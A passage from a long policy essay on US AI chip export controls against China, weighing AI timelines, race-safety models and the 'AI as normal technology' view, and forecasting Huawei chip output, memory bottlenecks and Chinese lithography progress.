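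That limit may not last. METR had found that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down, but by February 2026 its *Progress Report* (2026) described newer models as materially speeding them up. Overall, the evidence makes a fast software takeoff much easier to believe than when Amodei wrote in January 2025. It does not show that r is above 1, because a company can double its pace once without continuing to accelerate.

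### Copying, better algorithms and the chips to run models

The delay formula assumes that China has to match American effective compute by its own efforts. If it can steal or distil an American model, the delay is the shorter of the time it takes to catch up and the time it takes to copy. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold chip handicap causes a delay of 20 months. But if copying takes six months, the lead in model quality is only six months, and tighter chip controls do not lengthen it, though better security at American laboratories might.

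The value of chip controls also depends on how China catches up. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) test American strategy against eight possible worlds. They argue that the controls become essentially useless if China builds a good alternative supply of compute. They think the controls can still buy time if copying is easy because of theft, distillation or the spread of know-how.

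They can do so because a copied model needs chips to run on. At the 2025 shares that Segal gives, the United States could run about five copies of a model for every one that China ran. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Those shares would put roughly 1.5 billion of them in the United States and 300 million in China. If agents do AI research, the country with more of them would also improve its models faster, so theft would narrow the gap for a while without closing it. The fivefold advantage matters much less if a country needs only a few thousand agents, for example to find weaknesses in a power grid.

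Better algorithms are a more awkward problem for chip controls. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. According to Radar Digital, he credited rapid algorithmic progress. Three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, which shows how much can change after pretraining.

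By a rough calculation, 50,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months, assuming each chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a company achieves 40% of that in practice. DeepSeek reportedly had about that many chips of the same generation in early 2025, though some were slower. The controls were therefore never likely to stop a Chinese company from doing one training run of this size. This seems to conflict with Amodei's argument that the best AI would take millions of chips, at least if the chips are for a single run.

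Companies need chips for more than the final training run, though. They also use them to test the ideas behind it and to serve customers afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI-run algorithm research to speed up progress even without much larger training runs, but still calls compute an important foundation for research.

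Some algorithms also help the country with more chips most. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a very large one. A Chinese laboratory could copy such a technique the day it appeared and still gain less from it. The same effect makes r harder to estimate, because some apparent software progress comes from bigger training runs, which a software explosion on fixed hardware would not have. Davidson thinks the correction is small, and in his example it lowers the measured gain from about threefold to two and a half.

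### Speeding up at home

Doubling America's chips has the same effect on the ratio R as halving China's. At tenfold annual growth, either change adds about 3.6 months to the lead. But adding American chips also brings advanced AI sooner, including to China if it can copy the results, and leaves everyone less time to make it safe.

The case for expanding AI capacity at home can also depend more on when transformative AI arrives than the case for denying chips to rivals does. AI chips become obsolete within several years, so a data centre that opens in 2027 will add almost nothing to a lead in 2040 unless its owner keeps replacing the chips. A crash programme to buy chips therefore makes most sense if transformative AI is near. Power stations and trained researchers stay useful for longer and would help on either timeline. Sullivan and Feldman reserve the most extreme option, a new Manhattan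 Project, for a world where superintelligence is within reach, catching up is hard and China is racing. If China is not racing, they see little need for it.

*Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2013, is the best-known formal model of how haste affects safety. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its precaution. The fastest team wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of precaution. Enmity, e, also varies, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

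In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by d and takes precautions s. The follower can overtake by cutting its own precautions to just below s − d. Its expected payoff is then about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays more when s is greater than d/e. The leader can therefore take precautions of at most d/e without being overtaken, or full precautions if d/e is more than 1.

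With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can take 30% of full precautions. If enmity is only 0.5, it can take 60%. Export controls could easily increase both the lead, which makes the race safer, and enmity, which makes it more dangerous. If they doubled the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would still take 60% of full precautions. In the model, the danger can also increase when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about one another's progress.

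A leader has to choose to use its lead for safety, and American companies have begun to discuss how they might do so. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures for pacing but sees drawbacks in basing the limits on pretraining loss. If Chinese laboratories did not join, the American lead would roughly determine how long the participating laboratories could wait before being overtaken. On this reasoning, someone who wants AI development to slow down has a reason to support chip controls whether timelines are short or long.

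The race model is a poor guide to whether the United States is in such a race, because it assumes that one team wins everything. That is the critical window that supporters of race policies need to establish. The model also leaves out the possibility that a rival sabotages the leader's project, and safety work that makes AI more useful and so doesn't slow development. It can show that hostility might cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead, but not whether the present controls have done so, because nobody has measured d or e for the United States and China.

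## The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that there will be a critical window at all. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution, but over decades and with people in control throughout. If they are right, no country will win lasting dominance by building a particular model a year before its rivals, and the main argument for a race policy fails however soon that model appears.

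### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps: the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy, which they call diffusion. Invention can speed up much more than the other two. Since they think most of AI's benefits and harms come when people use it, they expect the slowest step to limit how quickly those effects arrive.

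Proponents' main example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else. The gains came once they rearranged the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan calls this final stage of reorganization "adaptation" in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a July keynote. He thinks it takes decades and has not really started for AI, even in software engineering.

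AI may face delays like those of the factory age, even though a software company can release a product to millions of people in a day. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI products often have to learn it on the job. The harm from mistakes also limits how fast developers can learn by trial and error. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to become superhuman at chess, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough for real roads before they could learn from it. The health software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

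### A lead of months

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Everyone could see when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics at once. They argue that there would be no similarly clear sign of AGI's arrival, because people define AGI in dozens of ways. Its arrival also would not transform an economy immediately, since companies would still have to build products and reorganise their work.

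They think export controls will widen the gap between American and Chinese AI by a few months at most, and say that supporters of the controls admit this. If AI takes decades to have its effects, they argue, a lead that is "a matter of months in a game of decades" is worth little.

The simple delay formula gives a lag of roughly a few months for a fivefold shortage of compute at the recent rate of growth. But some supporters of the controls don't accept so small a figure, and Amodei and Pottinger hoped for an advantage lasting decades.

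Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any country can keep a lead in invention, because hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI in private companies and cannot keep secrets on that scale. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind. They think America's real advantage is in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, where China is much further behind.

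Narayanan and Kapoor are also less worried than many safety researchers that a race will make governments careless. They argue that a government gains little by allowing unsafe AI products, because these mainly endanger its own people. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. However, the comparison covers only accidents with civilian products, and they explicitly leave out military AI. That is a serious gap here because American officials justified the 2022 export controls mainly on military grounds.

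### Evidence from earlier industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, provides much of the historical evidence that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and a related article, both from 2024, he thinks a country overtakes others by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across many industries. He compares this with the usual explanation, that a country gets ahead by monopolising innovation in new, fast-growing industries. Spreading a technology takes a long time and requires many competent engineers, so Ding emphasises education systems and technical associations.

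He tests the explanations on Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to America in the late twentieth century. He finds that the evidence favors diffusion. In a 2023 article he argues that people overrate China as a technological power because they look at its inventions and neglect how well it spreads them.

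Ding's research on armed forces partly fills the gap that Narayanan and Kapoor leave. He and Allan Dafoe concluded from the history of electricity in warfare that general-purpose technologies affect armies broadly, after a delay, and often through civilian industry. The armies that benefit most can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. This pattern makes a sudden military advantage from AI less likely. It also gives the United States a reason to care about China's chip industry over the long run, whether or not AGI is near.

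The history is only a rough guide to AI. Ding studied only three cases, and he chose them to compare explanations of why countries rise, not to test whether a leader can hold a rival back by withholding equipment. Unlike steam engines, AI may also be able to design better versions of itself and help owners reorganise their businesses.

We also cannot tell from history how many decades AI will take to spread, and the length of that period matters for chip policy. The estimate from ASML's head implied that America's lead in chipmaking would last until sometime between 2035 and 2040. That would cover most of the period if AI took fifteen years to spread, but only about the first third if it took forty.

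### The bet on AGI

Henry Farrell, another political scientist, applied similar doubts to American policy in January 2025 in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He was writing about the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, the AI Diffusion Rule. He argued that the plan would work only if several bets paid off:

- More compute keeps producing more powerful AI, and the best models need the best chips.
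- AGI is close, and whoever has it can use it to build still stronger AI.
- Export controls can actually keep the chips out of China.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security can run such a large scheme.
- The Trump administration wants to keep it.

The last bet failed within four months. Only the bet on AGI depends on dates, and it assumes both a short timeline and a fast takeoff. Farrell quotes an unnamed official who put American models six to 18 months ahead and said that "every minute counts". Farrell thinks such a lead would matter less, and fade sooner, if AGI did not arrive by 2027. He considers himself an AGI sceptic but concedes that the plan might work if the sceptics are wrong, because the United States would only need to stay ahead briefly.

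His doubts about enforcement apply on any timeline. American officials hoped export controls would work like financial sanctions, but sanctions rely on banks' dependence on the dollar system and on central clearing houses that record who pays whom. Nobody keeps comparable records of chip shipments, and companies can exploit vague product codes. Someone who expects AGI in two years could therefore still think the Diffusion Rule was a bad plan.

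### The plateau that did not happen

The February 2026 Brookings commentary used doubts about superintelligence to defend Trump's approval of H200 sales. It cited Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who said the 2022 controls came from a White House belief that advanced chips would drive AI progress. The commentary argued that by 2026 this kind of progress had stalled. New models improved modestly on some benchmarks and were hard to tell apart in practice, and future gains would come from useful applications. The commentary therefore favored looser rules, especially since the government planned to cap sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers and to require checks against military use.

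The claim about a plateau was wrong. Later results from OpenAI's research agents and METR's study of Anthropic both point to faster progress in 2026. Brookings was closer to right about the source of progress, since Anthropic's gains came in large part from better algorithms and did not require ever larger training runs. Google also stayed close to its rivals, as one would expect if models are becoming hard to tell apart. That gives reason to doubt that any company can keep a lead, but it isn't evidence that AI has stopped improving.

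The commentary's argument for looser controls therefore loses its main premise, though superintelligence could still be a long way off. Its point that Chinese companies build good models despite the controls does not depend on a plateau in AI progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI scoring poorly on benchmarks. In November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three coauthors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Both sides thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect such scores to mean that AI could replace the experts at work.

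They were less successful in predicting, in the joint essay, that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods until it could do virtually everything that top humans can. By mid-2026, AI as Normal Technology acknowledged "mounting evidence" of agents working for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. The barriers between good test scores and useful work may be falling faster than the two authors expected.

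### How quickly people and firms adopt AI

The data on use still mostly support slow diffusion. A survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has surely grown since then. Narayanan's more recent evidence is about why firms hold back from using AI.

His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes giving the same result each time, coping with small changes and recognising failure, improved by only five to ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can hand those tasks over, but if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything it does.

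Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only 1.5 times as fast. Engineers would still have to work out what customers need, test the product and take responsibility for it.

The wider economy looked fairly normal in the spring of 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* reports that the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts the claim that AI is affecting jobs slowly. He cites average growth, unemployment below five percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. These figures are weak evidence about adoption, since a firm can use AI heavily without laying anyone off.

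The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to install anything. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The project argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so much like a human assistant, that people can fit it into their work with little effort.

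These figures do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish using a tool from reorganising work around it. But the AI Futures Project also argues that only AI companies, governments and armed forces have to adopt AI quickly for it to be decisive. For export controls, this is a better objection than any survey of doctors, because slow adoption in hospitals and factories would matter little to the balance of power if an army or an AI laboratory could adopt it quickly. The Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, though an army can buy AI long before it changes how it fights.

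More capable AI might also speed up adoption everywhere. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits how fast it can progress. Ajeya Cotra asks whether AI could instead learn skills where data are plentiful and apply them where data are scarce. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so such learning need not take decades. The question remains unsettled, and Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. The evidence of faster AI research makes that exception harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

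### Chips for using AI widely

Defenders of the controls can accept that diffusion matters most and still want to restrict chips because, as Patel and Lambert stressed, running AI on a large scale takes a lot of compute. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* applies this point to the global competition for users, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* calls for tighter controls on the chips that run models.

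Newer models make this reply more convincing. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) explains that reasoning models perform better when they use more compute to answer a question. A model that works for ten minutes instead of five seconds occupies the same hardware 120 times as long. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Jordan Schneider concludes that countries will need far more compute for productivity and defence.

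So the argument about a few months' lead leaves out one effect of the controls. A Chinese company might get a new model only months late but still be unable to offer it to most of its customers until the chip shortage ends, which could take many years.

But a shortage of chips slows diffusion only if chips are the bottleneck. If firms adopt AI slowly because they have to retrain staff and redesign their work, their demand for compute also grows slowly, and Chinese factories have more time to meet it. The controls would slow diffusion in China most if Chinese firms wanted to adopt AI faster than Chinese factories could make chips. Anyone who defends the controls because they slow diffusion therefore has to expect either fairly rapid adoption or a very long delay in Chinese chipmaking.

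Chinese companies are also short of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their lack of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the gap in chips would remain even if the United States lifted every restriction.

### Which policies fit the view

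Narayanan and Kapoor classify export controls as nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For instance, a government would prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks by helping hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. They argue that nonproliferation cannot last, because the know-how is already public and training keeps getting cheaper. A country that relied on nonproliferation would also be badly prepared when somebody leaked a dangerous model.

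They took a milder view of chip controls in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling them "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree. But they thought the controls were far less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, because freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that people will get around any single point of control.

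Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Their argument is more convincing when applied to a small group that wants to misuse a published model than to a state that wants to run AI on a national scale. The state needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them or the machines used to produce them. Chip controls are therefore a poor defence against terrorists, but they may still limit how much AI China can use.

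If AI is a normal technology, the United States has no good reason to start a crash programme to build AGI first, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor call misguided, or to make large sacrifices to gain a few months on China. It could still refuse to sell chips to weapons laboratories, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not cover military AI. Equipment controls are harder to judge. They work slowly and could limit China's compute during the decades in which AI spreads, so the case for them does not depend on short timelines. But their supporters would have to defend them as part of an ordinary long-term rivalry, and Ding's evidence suggests that training more engineers at home may matter more in such a rivalry.

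Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions are wrong. That is sensible, because they agree in the Asterisk essay that their view will have failed if, within a decade, people develop and deploy AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything. Their three co-authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for developing such AI. Both sides support more transparency from AI companies and more technical expertise in government, which would be useful under either forecast.

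Chip controls do not pass this test as easily. They could be valuable if superintelligence is near, but otherwise they may cost American companies sales and encourage Chinese competitors. Derek Thompson can understand why someone who sees AI as a normal technology would let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. Narayanan and Kapoor do not endorse such sales. If they are right, a short lead matters less, but the case for selling also depends on whether sales would preserve American market share.

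## Forecasts of Chinese chip production

The length of China's chip shortage matters on any timeline. Amodei's argument holds only if the shortage lasts until powerful AI arrives. If AI takes decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, Chinese factories have decades to end the shortage. Forecasters have fairly good evidence about Chinese production up to 2030. For the early 2030s they have mostly company roadmaps and comparisons with the past, and they have very little evidence for later years.

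### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI made the most detailed public estimate. It studied Huawei because Huawei has the largest market share of any Chinese AI chip designer. The estimate uses each chip's rated speed to convert it into equivalents of the H100, a chip that dates from 2022.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | about 0.6 | about 3.9 |
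| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each Nvidia chip is six or seven times as powerful. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

Rated speed probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Huawei is stronger at connecting chips. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. However, distant chips in the Huawei system have to share slower connections.

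China's AI chip industry includes companies other than Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes the plans of a smaller rival. But Cambricon needs the same scarce memory and SMIC factories as Huawei, so some of its growth would reduce Huawei's production. The American industry also extends beyond Nvidia, since Google designs its own AI chips.

### Why memory is the first limit

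Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower, more common kind of memory. These chips are suited to processing a user's prompt but less suited to generating the answer, which requires moving much more data. About 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled since. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls on it took effect, and they will probably use up the last of them this year.

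To see what Huawei could sustain without foreign supplies, the study models production on Chinese HBM alone:

1. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.
2. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also gets everything from XMC, which makes a tenth as much.
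3. A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip.

On these assumptions, Huawei makes almost 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's almost 100 million. Huawei's 2028 figure is barely higher than its 2026 output because the model excludes foreign HBM and chips with slower memory. Its actual output could therefore be higher, or it could be lower if processors or packaging run short before memory does.

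The reason for the gap changes over those two years:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory makers can expand quickly, but SMIC cannot easily print finer circuits without EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more. Huawei therefore has to put more or larger pieces of silicon into each chip, and Nvidia is doing the same with better silicon. Huawei could also attach more processors to each gigabyte of memory, but that would take more wafers from SMIC.

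The ninefold figure depends partly on Epoch AI's guess that Nvidia's main 2028 chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Press reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. The gap is also smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data, instead of calculation speed. By that measure, Nvidia's advantage falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. Bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model, so China may be at less of a disadvantage in running AI than the headline figure implies.

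The only estimate for 2030 is a rough calculation that is generous to China. It assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month, compared with 1.4 million in some other estimates, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about a seventh of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. In the same model, Nvidia's output roughly quadruples between 2026 and 2028. If it quadrupled again by 2030, Huawei's share that year would be 3% to 4.5%, about the same as in 2026.

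### Higher estimates of wafer production

SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese factories. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They considered these estimates conservative. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

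The two studies agree that HBM is the bottleneck, even though that figure sounds very different from 1.5 million. Their agreement is not independent, because Epoch AI takes its forecast of CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis. The studies differ mainly in what they count. Patel and colleagues count chips, and an Ascend 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, judging by the totals in the Epoch study. Five million of them would equal about 4 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's output this year, so China would still be far behind even with all the memory it wanted.

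Other sources are less optimistic about the factories. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers in February. The goal was 100,000 within one to two years, and some of Nikkei's sources mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. Estimates of current production differ by more than a factor of two, perhaps partly because SemiAnalysis counts capacity and Nikkei counts output.

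Estimating chip production from the number of wafers also requires the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects are scattered over the wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If 70% of phone processors of 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of chips of 800 square millimetres would work at the same density of defects. Huawei has already reduced the size of the pieces of silicon in its main AI chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, which at that density would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

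Even so, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) doubts that SMIC's newest process is good enough for data-centre chips. The firm took apart a Huawei phone chip and found that the process works at that size, but it expects yields to be too low for data-centre chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses this process for its current AI chips, so if TechInsights is right, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is too high.

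### Chinese lithography in late 2026

The best lithography machines China can buy are immersion DUV machines. They focus light more sharply by shining it through a thin layer of water (Lee 2026, *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

China began making its own immersion DUV machines in 2026. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna leads the work, and the plan is to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The Chinese machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

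Chinese chipmaking tools are more competitive outside lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) notes that Chinese toolmakers already outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material on a wafer.

The Chinese-made DUV machines make little difference to China's chip output for now. Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and they can still buy an ASML model capable of making 7-nanometre chips. A domestic supplier would become important if Western governments stopped those sales or the servicing of machines already in China, as bills in Congress would require.

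EUV machines are much further off. China completed a prototype in early 2025 that fills almost an entire factory floor. It produces EUV light but has not made a working chip, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source and promised commercial use within three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

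A light source is only one part of an EUV machine. To be useful to a factory, the machine must print good patterns on many wafers an hour, day after day, with few errors. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, but chipmakers did not use them in commercial production until 2019.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China will make 5-nanometre chips with EUV. One method counts from the start of commercial EUV development. An American consortium began that work in 1997, and TSMC made its first 5-nanometre chips with EUV 23 years later, in 2020. China began sometime between 2015 and 2021, so the same interval gives a date between 2038 and 2044. The other method counts from China's 2025 prototype, which resembles the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Those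 tools came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's chips, which gives a date between 2037 and 2039.

The same methods give dates between 2032 and 2038 for immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale. The Swiss bank UBS is more optimistic and, according to TrendForce, expects high-volume production of immersion DUV systems within two to five years. UBS agrees that EUV machines are unlikely within a decade.

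The Aishengna machines reported in July do not so far contradict the mid-2030s forecast made a month earlier, although ChinaTechNews.com presented them as an embarrassment for it. The forecast was about machines that chipmakers use on a large scale for 7-nanometre production, and nobody has shown that Aishengna's machines can do that.

The forecast also relies on the history of one company, ASML, which is a more basic weakness that AI Futures Project acknowledges. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, can take its older machines apart, and have hired some of its former staff. The Chinese state is also willing to pay for years of losses. But ASML had world-leading suppliers of mirrors and lasers, and TSMC as a partner for testing. Chinese suppliers are much less experienced, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines when they could get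 ASML's.

AI could also bring these dates forward. Coding agents can already help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine, and stronger systems might run simulations and experiments. The production forecasts therefore depend partly on AI timelines. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, a 2040 forecast for Chinese EUV based on the pace of human engineers would no longer be reliable.

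### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what Chinese companies can do with the chipmaking machines and parts they already have, and to overestimate how soon those companies will make the machines that are hardest to build.

SMIC's 7-nanometre chips of 2022, made without EUV, are the best-known surprise of the first kind, and Huawei's production in 2025 is another. Patel and colleagues rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips for that year and estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI later arrived at about 800,000. Many of those chips contained TSMC-made processors that Huawei had obtained in violation of the controls, so the total reflects Huawei's ability to get around the controls more than SMIC's ability to make chips.

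Patel and colleagues then made the same kind of mistake. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026, and fewer than it made in 2025. They forecast enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which was close to the current estimate of 240,000. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, and Huawei designed a chip around it that makes up half of this year's production.

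Forecasts about lithography have mostly predicted progress too early. In November 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) gave a 37% chance that China would have high-volume immersion DUV machines before 2026. As far as anyone outside China knows, it did not. A companion question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), gave a 45% chance of high-volume EUV machines before 2030, which now looks much too high.

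In 2025 forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave a 90% chance that a Chinese factory would use EUV in volume production before 2033. That forecast is hard to reconcile with UBS or with ASML's history. They also gave an 80% chance that someone would use a Chinese immersion DUV machine in volume production before 2028. Aishengna's machines make that quite possible, but using a few of them on the less demanding layers of a chip might be enough to meet the question's wording without much effect on the supply of AI chips.

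Official goals and company announcements have a worse record. In 2002 a state research programme chose the Shanghai company SMEE to build a DUV machine less advanced than an immersion machine. The programme fell well short, and the government had to renew the effort in 2008. SMEE built a prototype in 2011 and has still not sold it commercially, according to AI Futures Project. These are only a few cases, and most of the forecasts were never formally scored, but they are a reason to expect Huawei to find more ways around its memory shortage and to discount promises of EUV machines by 2030.

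### How long the American advantage might last

| Period | Main limit on Chinese AI chips | What the forecasts support |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | HBM | Huawei makes a few percent of Nvidia's computing power, or less |
| 2028–2030 | Computing power per chip | Chinese output grows many times over, but the gap stays large |
| 2030–2035 | Stacked processors, yields and home-made DUV machines | The gap could narrow or persist |
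| After 2035 | EUV machines, or whatever replaces them | Rough dates for first commercial use, with no estimate of chip output |

The shortage will probably last until 2030. To end it sooner, China would need much more memory, far more wafers and better processors, and progress on one would leave production limited by another. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese experts do not seem to expect a sudden breakthrough either. A group of academics and industry executives proposed a fully domestic 7-nanometre production line in trial operation as a goal for the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018.

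Chinese chip production in the early 2030s is harder to predict because Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Its method, which it calls LogicFolding, stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. The first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

China has a real chance of making stacked chips, because it has strong packaging companies and can still import many of the necessary tools. But AI chips are harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter, and a stacked chip works only if both layers do. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips of 800 square millimetres would. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with much finer circuits in 2028, two years before Huawei.

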